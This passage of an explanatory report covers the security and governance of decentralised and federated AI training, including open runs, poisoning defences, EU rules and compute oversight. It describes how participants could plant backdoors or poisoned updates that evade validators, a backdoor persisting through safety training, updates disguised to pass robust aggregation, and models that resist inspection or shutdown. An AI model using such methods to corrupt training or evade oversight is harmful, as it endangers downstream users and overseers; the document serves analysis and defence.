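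A participant with a good rating could also suddenly sabotage training by sending a harmful update before the rating had time to fall. The validator in the first run tested five participants per round. If the Covenant validator did the same with its 24 or so active participants, each had about an 80% chance of avoiding the loss test in any round. Scaling limits the damage from one update but does not detect harmful updates. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge the risks of both undetected attackers and a single bad update.

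The system also depends on the validator. Bittensor can combine scores from several validators, who must deposit tokens that they may lose if they behave dishonestly. But in the first run, only the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of top participants and the saved copies of the model.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B, which ran from May 14 to June 23, 2026, allowed much smaller machines than the Covenant run did. Each machine held only part of the model, so a single consumer graphics card was enough. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed by 176 operators helped train the model on 500 billion tokens.

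Applicants needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory and downloaded at 703 megabits per second. Many of the machines were therefore probably servers or professional workstations rather than home computers.

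The admission service, called the Authorizer, checked that each applicant met these requirements, could be reached by other machines and was running an unmodified version of the software. Without trusted hardware, a software check generally has to rely on what the applicant's computer reports, which a skilled attacker might fake. The Authorizer then assigned each accepted machine to a stage and gave it a signed, short-lived credential that other machines could verify without contacting Pluralis. Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

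A new machine's parameters did not count towards the average for its first 500 steps, or about seven hours. Avraham and colleagues introduced this delay to keep machines with outdated parameters from disrupting training. It also slows down an attacker who wants to corrupt the average. But the new machine processed real batches during the last 100 of those steps, so it could have passed false activations to other stages. Avraham and colleagues do not describe checks on activations like those in Pluralis's own SENTINEL.

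The pool's processors were together rated at 39,749 trillion operations per second, equivalent to roughly 40 H100s at about 989 trillion each. The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, 63% of what a centralised cluster of H100s with the same total rating would process with a similar model, so the pool performed like roughly 25 H100s. Llama 3 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s. At least 30% of the pool's capacity came from Pluralis, which supplied all the machines for the first and last stages and four for each stage in between.

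Contributors came and went throughout, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A large group left at once around step 40,000, which disturbed training, but the loss recovered within a few thousand steps. The final loss was 2.41. A centralised comparison run had a slightly lower loss over the first 27,000 steps. That run used the same compression, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but it doesn't measure how much the compression reduced quality.

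### Could a contributor copy the model?

Pluralis wants contributors to share the income from a model, which would be difficult if any of them could take a copy and use it for free. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights (the model's parameters). This is true of the contributors, who could join only the five middle stages and so had access to at most 20 of the model's 32 layers. But Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of every stage, so it could have assembled the whole model.

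If contributors could join every stage, one might leave and rejoin under new names to collect the model piece by piece. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), also from Pluralis, proposes changing the stages regularly so that pieces from different times do not fit together.

Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies by 3, so together they multiply by 6. The first stage generates a random number, say 5, multiplies its factor by it, and sends it to the next stage, which divides its factor by it. The factors become 10 and 0.6, whose product is still 6. Repeating this later with 4 gives 40 and 0.15. An attacker who copied the first stage before the second change and the next stage after it has 10 and 0.15, which multiply to 1.5 instead of 6.

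A real model uses a table of random numbers instead of a single one, with about 4 million entries for a model the size of Llama 3.2 1B. Both stages discard the table after use. A newcomer must wait for two changes before joining, because someone who saw both sides of a single change could undo it. In training tests, changing the stages every 100 steps increased training time by 1.6% and barely changed the final loss.

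An attacker could also put mismatched pieces together and repair the model with further training. Long and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.2 1B and used at least 60% of the computing needed to reach the same quality from scratch, so stealing the pieces would save at most 40%. That may be enough to deter attackers from stealing a very expensive model, but is less likely to deter them from stealing a small one.

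The method does not help if an attacker has a machine in every stage at once, because those pieces fit together. Long and colleagues assume that an attacker has too few machines for this. But in a pipeline with seven stages, 20 machines assigned at random would cover every stage about 70% of the time. Those 20 machines would cost about $24 an hour at the cloud price that Dolatabadi and colleagues used, $1.21 per machine per hour. A run that relied on this method would therefore need many more stages or strong protection against Sybil attacks.

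The researchers simulated all of this on single machines, and their training tests used the Muon optimizer. Pluralis-8B used Adam with weight decay, and its published settings do not include the random changes. Keeping a model from being copied also creates safety risks. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect such a model's parameters or easily shut it down.

### Did anyone cheat?

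The reports on the two open runs describe no confirmed attacks. *Covenant-72B* says that Gauntlet filtered out submissions that seemed poor or dishonest, such as those "suspected of copying", but doesn't say how many or describe any specific case. An average of 7.5 updates per round went unused, but many may have been honest, since the run accepted at most 20 a round and some updates were just of lower quality.

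Pluralis reported that its service received 3.33 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and refused 99.98% of them. There were so many requests mainly because the run was full and the applicants' software kept retrying. About 89% of refusals were for lack of space and 10.5% were for badly formed requests. Fewer than 0.5% had other causes, including outdated or modified software, closed network ports and invalid credentials. Some of the modified software may have come from attackers, but people could also have changed it for harmless reasons.

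These records are weak evidence that the defences work. Both models were far behind the best available, so a saboteur had little to gain. People who wanted payment had more reason to cheat in the Covenant run, but outsiders can't calculate what share of false updates Gauntlet caught without knowing how many were sent and caught. A backdoor that worked as intended would not appear in either report.

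### The dispute over Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, weeks after publishing its model, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports accusations by Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, against Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves. The two had worked together and are both co-authors of the original Gauntlet paper.

Bittensor presents itself as a network that no single party controls. Three people jointly hold the keys needed to approve upgrades. Dare said Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes without consulting anyone. Dare also accused Steeves of taking "punitive actions" against Covenant AI by stopping new tokens from flowing to its projects, removing its control over its discussion channels, retiring its infrastructure and timing token sales to pressure the company.

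Steeves denied the specific charges the next day. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves wrote, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions" (the flow of new tokens). Steeves had sold some tokens tied to Covenant AI's projects, saying the projects were not running, and argued that any holder's sales affect the flow in the same way. The sales came to less than 1% of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts, but said the posts were honest criticism and Dare had remained a moderator. Steeves did not know what the accusation about the infrastructure meant.

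Steeves did not respond to the broader claim about control over upgrades, so the public statements do not settle it. Both sides agree that one large investor's sales could affect a project's funding. The price of Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours of the announcement. Covenant-72B was already finished, but if a run had still been under way, the fall could have driven away participants who were there for the money. Gauntlet's protections against dishonest participants do not cover disputes between the people who run the network.

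### How far behind are these runs?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computing used in decentralised training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. The largest runs still used about 1,000 times less than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Computing for leading models was growing fivefold a year, so if both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

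4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

The gap would therefore take about five years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, until mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised runs will catch up this decade, mainly because it does not expect their organisers to find enough processors. The largest data centres at the time held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, and some of the rest stands idle, but organisers have to persuade the owners to contribute it. The richest AI companies, meanwhile, can build data centres that train more efficiently. Slow links are a smaller obstacle, since researchers have not yet combined all the known ways of saving bandwidth.

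Two earlier projects suggest how much computing volunteers and investors might supply. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. Running at that rate for 100 days would be enough to train a model like GPT-4 or Llama 3, but not a 2025 frontier model. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum could have bought enough AI processors to train one. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Even then, the methods that save bandwidth would somewhat reduce the quality of the models.

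The two open runs of 2026 fell short of 20-fold annual growth in training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect reported on 15 months earlier. Growth of 20-fold a year would have made it about 42 times as much. Pluralis-8B used 3.1 × 10²² operations, half as much as INTELLECT-1.

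## What follows for the organisations and governments that rely on such models?

Anyone can download Covenant-72B and build a service on it. A company that does so depends on at least 70 participants whom it knows only by their blockchain identities, and its customers may not know which model they are using. If one participant planted a backdoor, every service built on the model could contain it. Further training by the company might not remove it, since one of the backdoors that Ersoy and colleagues planted in a pipeline still worked more than 60% of the time after safety training.

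Services can also fail together because a model is unavailable. If 40 hospitals send their scans to one central service, an outage stops all 40. If each hospital runs its own copy, an outage affects only that hospital, but someone has to replace a faulty model in 40 places.

### A diagnostic model trained by ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals use federated learning to train a model that finds tumours in lung scans, and 40 other hospitals use the finished model. An attacker breaks into one of the ten and sends updates that make the model worse at finding one kind of tumour.

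The 40 hospitals each check 50 scans a day, or 2,000 in total, and 1 scan in 100 shows this kind of tumour. If the model used to find 90% of these tumours and now finds 60%, it misses six more every day. But its overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points, and it misses only about one extra tumour a week at each hospital. Doctors may learn of a missed tumour months later, when the patient returns with symptoms. The hospitals would probably see the pattern only if they pooled their results and sorted them by type of tumour.

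| Party | How it could corrupt the model | What it might notice | What it could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member hospital | False updates or wrongly labelled scans | Worse results for its own patients | Leave the group and go back to an older copy |
| Server operator | Changing the model, or leaving out a member's updates | Unusual updates, unless secure aggregation hides them | Return to a checkpoint or organise new training |
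| Supplier of the starting model | A backdoor that is present before training begins | Very little, since it sees no patients | Publish a corrected version |
| Hospital that only uses the model | It has no part in training | Missed tumours, once patients return | Stop using the model |

Returning to a checkpoint helps only if someone can tell when the attack began. If the false updates started in round 200, a checkpoint from round 400 already contains the damage. The operator cannot just subtract the false updates either, because from round 201 on, the other nine hospitals computed their own updates for a corrupted model. The safest repair is to go back to round 199 and retrain without the tenth hospital, which requires the other nine to supply their data and computers again.

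Dang and colleagues recommend rollback or fallback policies for safety-critical systems. The natural fallback here is for radiologists to read the scans without the model. A hospital that has cut its radiology staff because of the model may not have enough radiologists when it has to switch the model off.

### What the rules require, and who is liable

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the provider, the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name. In the example, the provider might be the server's operator or a company that the ten hospitals own together. A hospital that only sends updates would probably not be the provider, even if its updates caused harm.

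The main provision on security, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Measures such as backup and fail-safe plans can make a system robust.

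The wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act fits federated learning poorly. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a hospital that takes part in the training is authorised to send updates. In the article, "model poisoning" means tampering with pre-trained components, whereas federated learning researchers usually use the term for false updates. A provider would be unwise to rely on these gaps, since the article's general duty of robustness and its mention of data poisoning are not limited to outsiders. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) also identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is intended to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details.

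None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets these dates for high-risk systems:

| System | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, which include medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
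| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A diagnostic model that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years if its design does not change and no public authority is meant to use it. Medical device law would still apply.

The missing standards are one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since completed one harmonised standard, on quality management. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply, but there is not yet one for cybersecurity.

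Fines under the AI Act do not compensate patients, so a patient whose tumour the model missed would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on medical negligence or defective products. If the provider paid compensation and wanted to recover it from the hospital that sent the false updates, it would need to prove which hospital sent them. Signed updates would be good evidence if the server had kept them, but with secure aggregation the server never sees individual updates.

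The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging, but it does not specifically require a copy of every member's update. Keeping such copies is also risky because updates can reveal patient data. The hospitals would benefit from a contract, signed before training starts, that states who the provider is, who keeps which records and for how long, and who pays if a member is found to have caused the damage. The 2026 amendment adds fines for breaking the Act's rules on cooperation and written agreements between providers and their suppliers, though it is unclear whether a hospital that sends updates counts as a supplier.

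American guidance is mostly voluntary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the standards agency NIST, provides a common vocabulary for attacks. It sorts attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and adds misuse for generative models. It also covers federated learning and the limits of existing defences, which could help the hospitals decide what to ask a supplier.

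*AI Data Security* gives more practical advice. The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and international partners issued it in May 2025, mainly for government agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guidance's three main concerns as the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. The first of the guidance's ten steps is to verify data sources. In federated learning the server cannot inspect the data, so each hospital would have to verify its own sources, and the others would have to trust that it had done so.

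### Can a model trained on unverified data be secure?

Article 15 assumes that providers can reach an appropriate level of both accuracy and security. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that this is impossible for large models trained on varied, unverified data from many people.

The argument starts from three features of such models. First, much of the training data comes from people whom nobody has vetted. Half the data for Google's PaLM language model came from social media conversations, and only 4% from Wikipedia. Second, the models have enough parameters to memorise much of this data, and seem to need to do so to be accurate. Third, people give different answers to the same prompt, so an attacker's false answer can pass for an unusual opinion. For example, some would complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is"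 with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams.

Training consists largely of averaging numbers computed from each person's data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore argue that securing training is at least as hard as computing an average securely, and they prove a limit on how well anyone can do that. Suppose 1,000 people, one of them malicious, each send a value for one parameter, and the server receives −1 from 999 of them and +1 from the other. If the malicious person sent the +1, the average of the honest values is −1. If they sent one of the −1s, it is about −0.998. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong by at least 0.001 in one of them.

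For a model with 10¹² parameters, the squared errors add up to

10¹² × 0.001² = 10⁶

which is the figure that El-Mhamdi and colleagues give. It sounds enormous, but it comes from adding up a trillion tiny errors. Each is a thousandth of the size of an honest value, the same as the attacker's share of the participants. An error of that size could be harmless if it were spread evenly over the model. It could also do real damage if honest updates nearly cancelled out, or if the attacker concentrated it on a single behaviour. The theorem limits how accurate the average can be, but it does not say how much harm the error does.

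The limit for privacy also looks less severe when measured against the size of the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that a differentially private average of N people's vectors, each with d entries of about size 1, has a squared error of at least d² / N². They conclude that people must far outnumber parameters. But the squared length of each vector is itself about d, so the relative error is

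√(d² / N²) / √d = √d / N

This is 0.001 for a trillion parameters and a billion people, but 10 for ten hospitals and only 10,000 parameters. An average that hid each hospital's whole contribution would therefore be useless. The theorem does allow private training with very many people, at least in principle. Google's small keyboard models show that it can work in practice, but even their best guarantee, an ε of 4.7, is far weaker than the value well below 1 that El-Mhamdi and colleagues want.

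Their argument about poisoning depends on participants having different data. They acknowledge that training can be made secure if most participants are honest and each has plenty of data from the same source. An open run comes close to this if the organisers give every participant a similar portion of web text. Honest participants' updates are then fairly similar, but strangers wrote the text and could have poisoned it.

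Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much of that text an attacker has to control. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens and found that planting a backdoor took nearly the same number of poisoned documents in each case. The share the attacker needed was therefore roughly 43 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest. This result does not follow from the theorem, whose minimum error shrinks along with the attacker's share. The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem that unverified data is dangerous, though it does not prove that every possible defence must fail.

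A model that memorised everything would fall under the exception that Karimireddy and colleagues proved, in which training can reach the best model despite a few attackers. But disagreement limits memorisation, because no model can give both Federer and Williams as its single most likely answer to the same question. The impossibility argument is therefore strongest where honest people disagree, as they do about politics or in borderline diagnoses, and weaker where there is a right answer that most of the data supports.

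It also doesn't cover developers who can check where their data comes from. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend certifying data providers and giving each person one verifiable digital identity, which would make fake accounts harder to create. They also want regulators to presume that large models break the law until their developers show otherwise, as with new medicines. The AI Act does this only in part, by requiring an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale.

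### When the operator misuses the model

Members of a federation also have to trust the operator after training ends. The ten hospitals might agree to train a model for research and later find that the operator had sold it to an insurer. Huang and colleagues give real examples of terms that were changed or not followed, though none involved federated learning. Meta's usage policy for Llama 2 prohibited military use, but Meta later gave the US government and its contractors access for national security purposes. The developers of WizardCoder released it under a commercial licence even though they had trained it on restricted data from OpenAI.

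CAMOMARK, which Huang and colleagues presented in October 2026, lets a member test whether a language model was trained on the member's data. It builds on text watermarks. At each position in a text, a secret key selects part of the vocabulary, for example a quarter, as favoured words, and a language model writes text that uses these words more often than expected by chance. Another model trained on this text becomes slightly more likely to predict the same words. The member can later run its marked text through a suspect model and check whether the model favours those words in its predictions.

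The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the model had not been trained on the marked text. Huang and colleagues count any value below 0.05 as a detection.

Ordinary watermarks survive plain averaging, but a dishonest server can remove them with a robust aggregation rule such as RandEigen, which treats the marked updates as outliers. CAMOMARK therefore disguises the updates. It leaves the words unchanged and adjusts their embeddings E to

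minimise over E: ‖g(E) − g_clean‖² + λ · (1 − cosine of the angle between E and E₀)

Here g(E) is the gradient from the marked text, and g_clean is a typical gradient from unmarked text, which the member estimates by training a private copy of the model on its own ordinary data. The first term makes the update look normal. The second keeps the embeddings close to their real values E₀, so that the model still learns the marked words. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The remaining effect in each round is small, but it always pushes in the same direction, so it builds up.

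The researchers tested this with 30 participants and models of 0.4 to 1 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Qwen, a 600-million-parameter model that they trained to follow instructions.

| Watermark and aggregation | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark, plain averaging | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Ordinary watermark, RandEigen | 0.39 |
| CAMOMARK, RandEigen, one member testing alone | 0.018 |
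| CAMOMARK, RandEigen, two members testing together | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| CAMOMARK, RandEigen, four members testing together | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A member testing alone detected the mark in all six combinations of model and dataset, but with p-values as high as 0.046. An innocent model would produce a result like that about once in 22 tests, which justifies asking questions but is weak support for a lawsuit. Members who pool their keys usually get much stronger evidence, but three members who tested the smallest model together got a p-value of 0.10.

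An operator can also try to remove the mark after training. Huang and colleagues tried this by training the models further on clean data, setting the models' smallest parameters to zero, or training new models on the original models' answers. In 21 of 54 such tests, a member testing alone could no longer detect the mark, but two members testing together detected it every time.

The method watermarks text, so it would not help the hospitals, whose model reads scans. It reveals misuse but does not stop it. It also brings the members into conflict with the server. A technique that gets a watermark past the server's filter might get a backdoor past it too, but an honest operator who blocks suspicious updates may be removing the members' only means of checking on the operator.

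### Can governments still see who is training?

Because large data centres are easy to find, governments that want to supervise powerful models have considered doing so through the computers that train them. Kryś and colleagues (2025) warn that training over slow links could weaken this approach.

One of their concerns is that a developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies to avoid attention. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer who needed 10²⁶ could rent a twentieth from each of 20 companies, and each would see only 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. The duties would still apply to the model, but no single cloud company could tell. The companies might notice regular exchanges of data with the same outside addresses, but only if they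 shared what they knew. The exchanges can also be infrequent (38 minutes apart in INTELLECT-1), and Kryś and colleagues note that participants could delay them to disguise the pattern.

Another concern is that nobody could shut down a run that had no central coordinator. Someone who wants to stop a dangerous model today can go to the company that runs the data centre. In a true peer-to-peer network, if some machines were shut down, the rest would reorganise and continue.

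Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, think fears that decentralised training will escape detection are overstated, as Transformer reports in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even counting all their sites, so governments could monitor their chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use. The article adds that connecting secret sites would take large amounts of optical fibre, and governments would notice the construction.

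The point about fibre has since weakened, because Google has used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model across four regions over links that many businesses could rent. The point about chips has held up better. Training Covenant-72B took only about a twentieth of the computing needed to reach the EU's threshold. Kryś and colleagues agree that computing power still matters, and expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

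Reinforcement learning could change this, as Transformer also warns, because machines that generate answers need to exchange far less data. But Prime Intellect, which used this method over the internet for INTELLECT-2, returned to centralised training for its next model, so companies do not yet seem to prefer the decentralised version.

Shutting down the open runs of 2026 during training would not have been difficult, because both depended on services run by a known company that a regulator could have contacted. Once the Covenant team had published the model, however, nobody could recall the copies.

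### Does spreading out the training also spread power?

Supporters of decentralised training want to keep a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone else depends on, and Kryś and colleagues see this as a real benefit. They add that if data stays with its owners during training, models could learn from private information that people will not hand to an AI company, and countries could cooperate on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad. The ten hospitals use federated learning for much the same reason.

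*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, which Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen published at the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026, broadly surveys such efforts. It draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. Vance-Law and Bligen conclude that chip manufacturing and the training of leading models remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. They argue that these alternatives can be useful without matching the best models.

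The survey is good evidence that such systems exist, and its admission about chips and leading models is credible because it goes against the centre's own cause. The survey is weaker evidence of how well the alternatives work, since the interviewees build or study them and the builders wrote the three case studies. A model for lung scans supports the claim about usefulness, because it has to be good at only one task and can be far smaller than a leading language model.

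Contributing computers to a training run also does not guarantee any control over the model. The Covenant run's hardware requirements excluded most individuals, and the people who lent machines to Pluralis never held the whole model. If hospitals in a federation own the server together, they can decide who may use the model and replace an operator who breaks the agreement.
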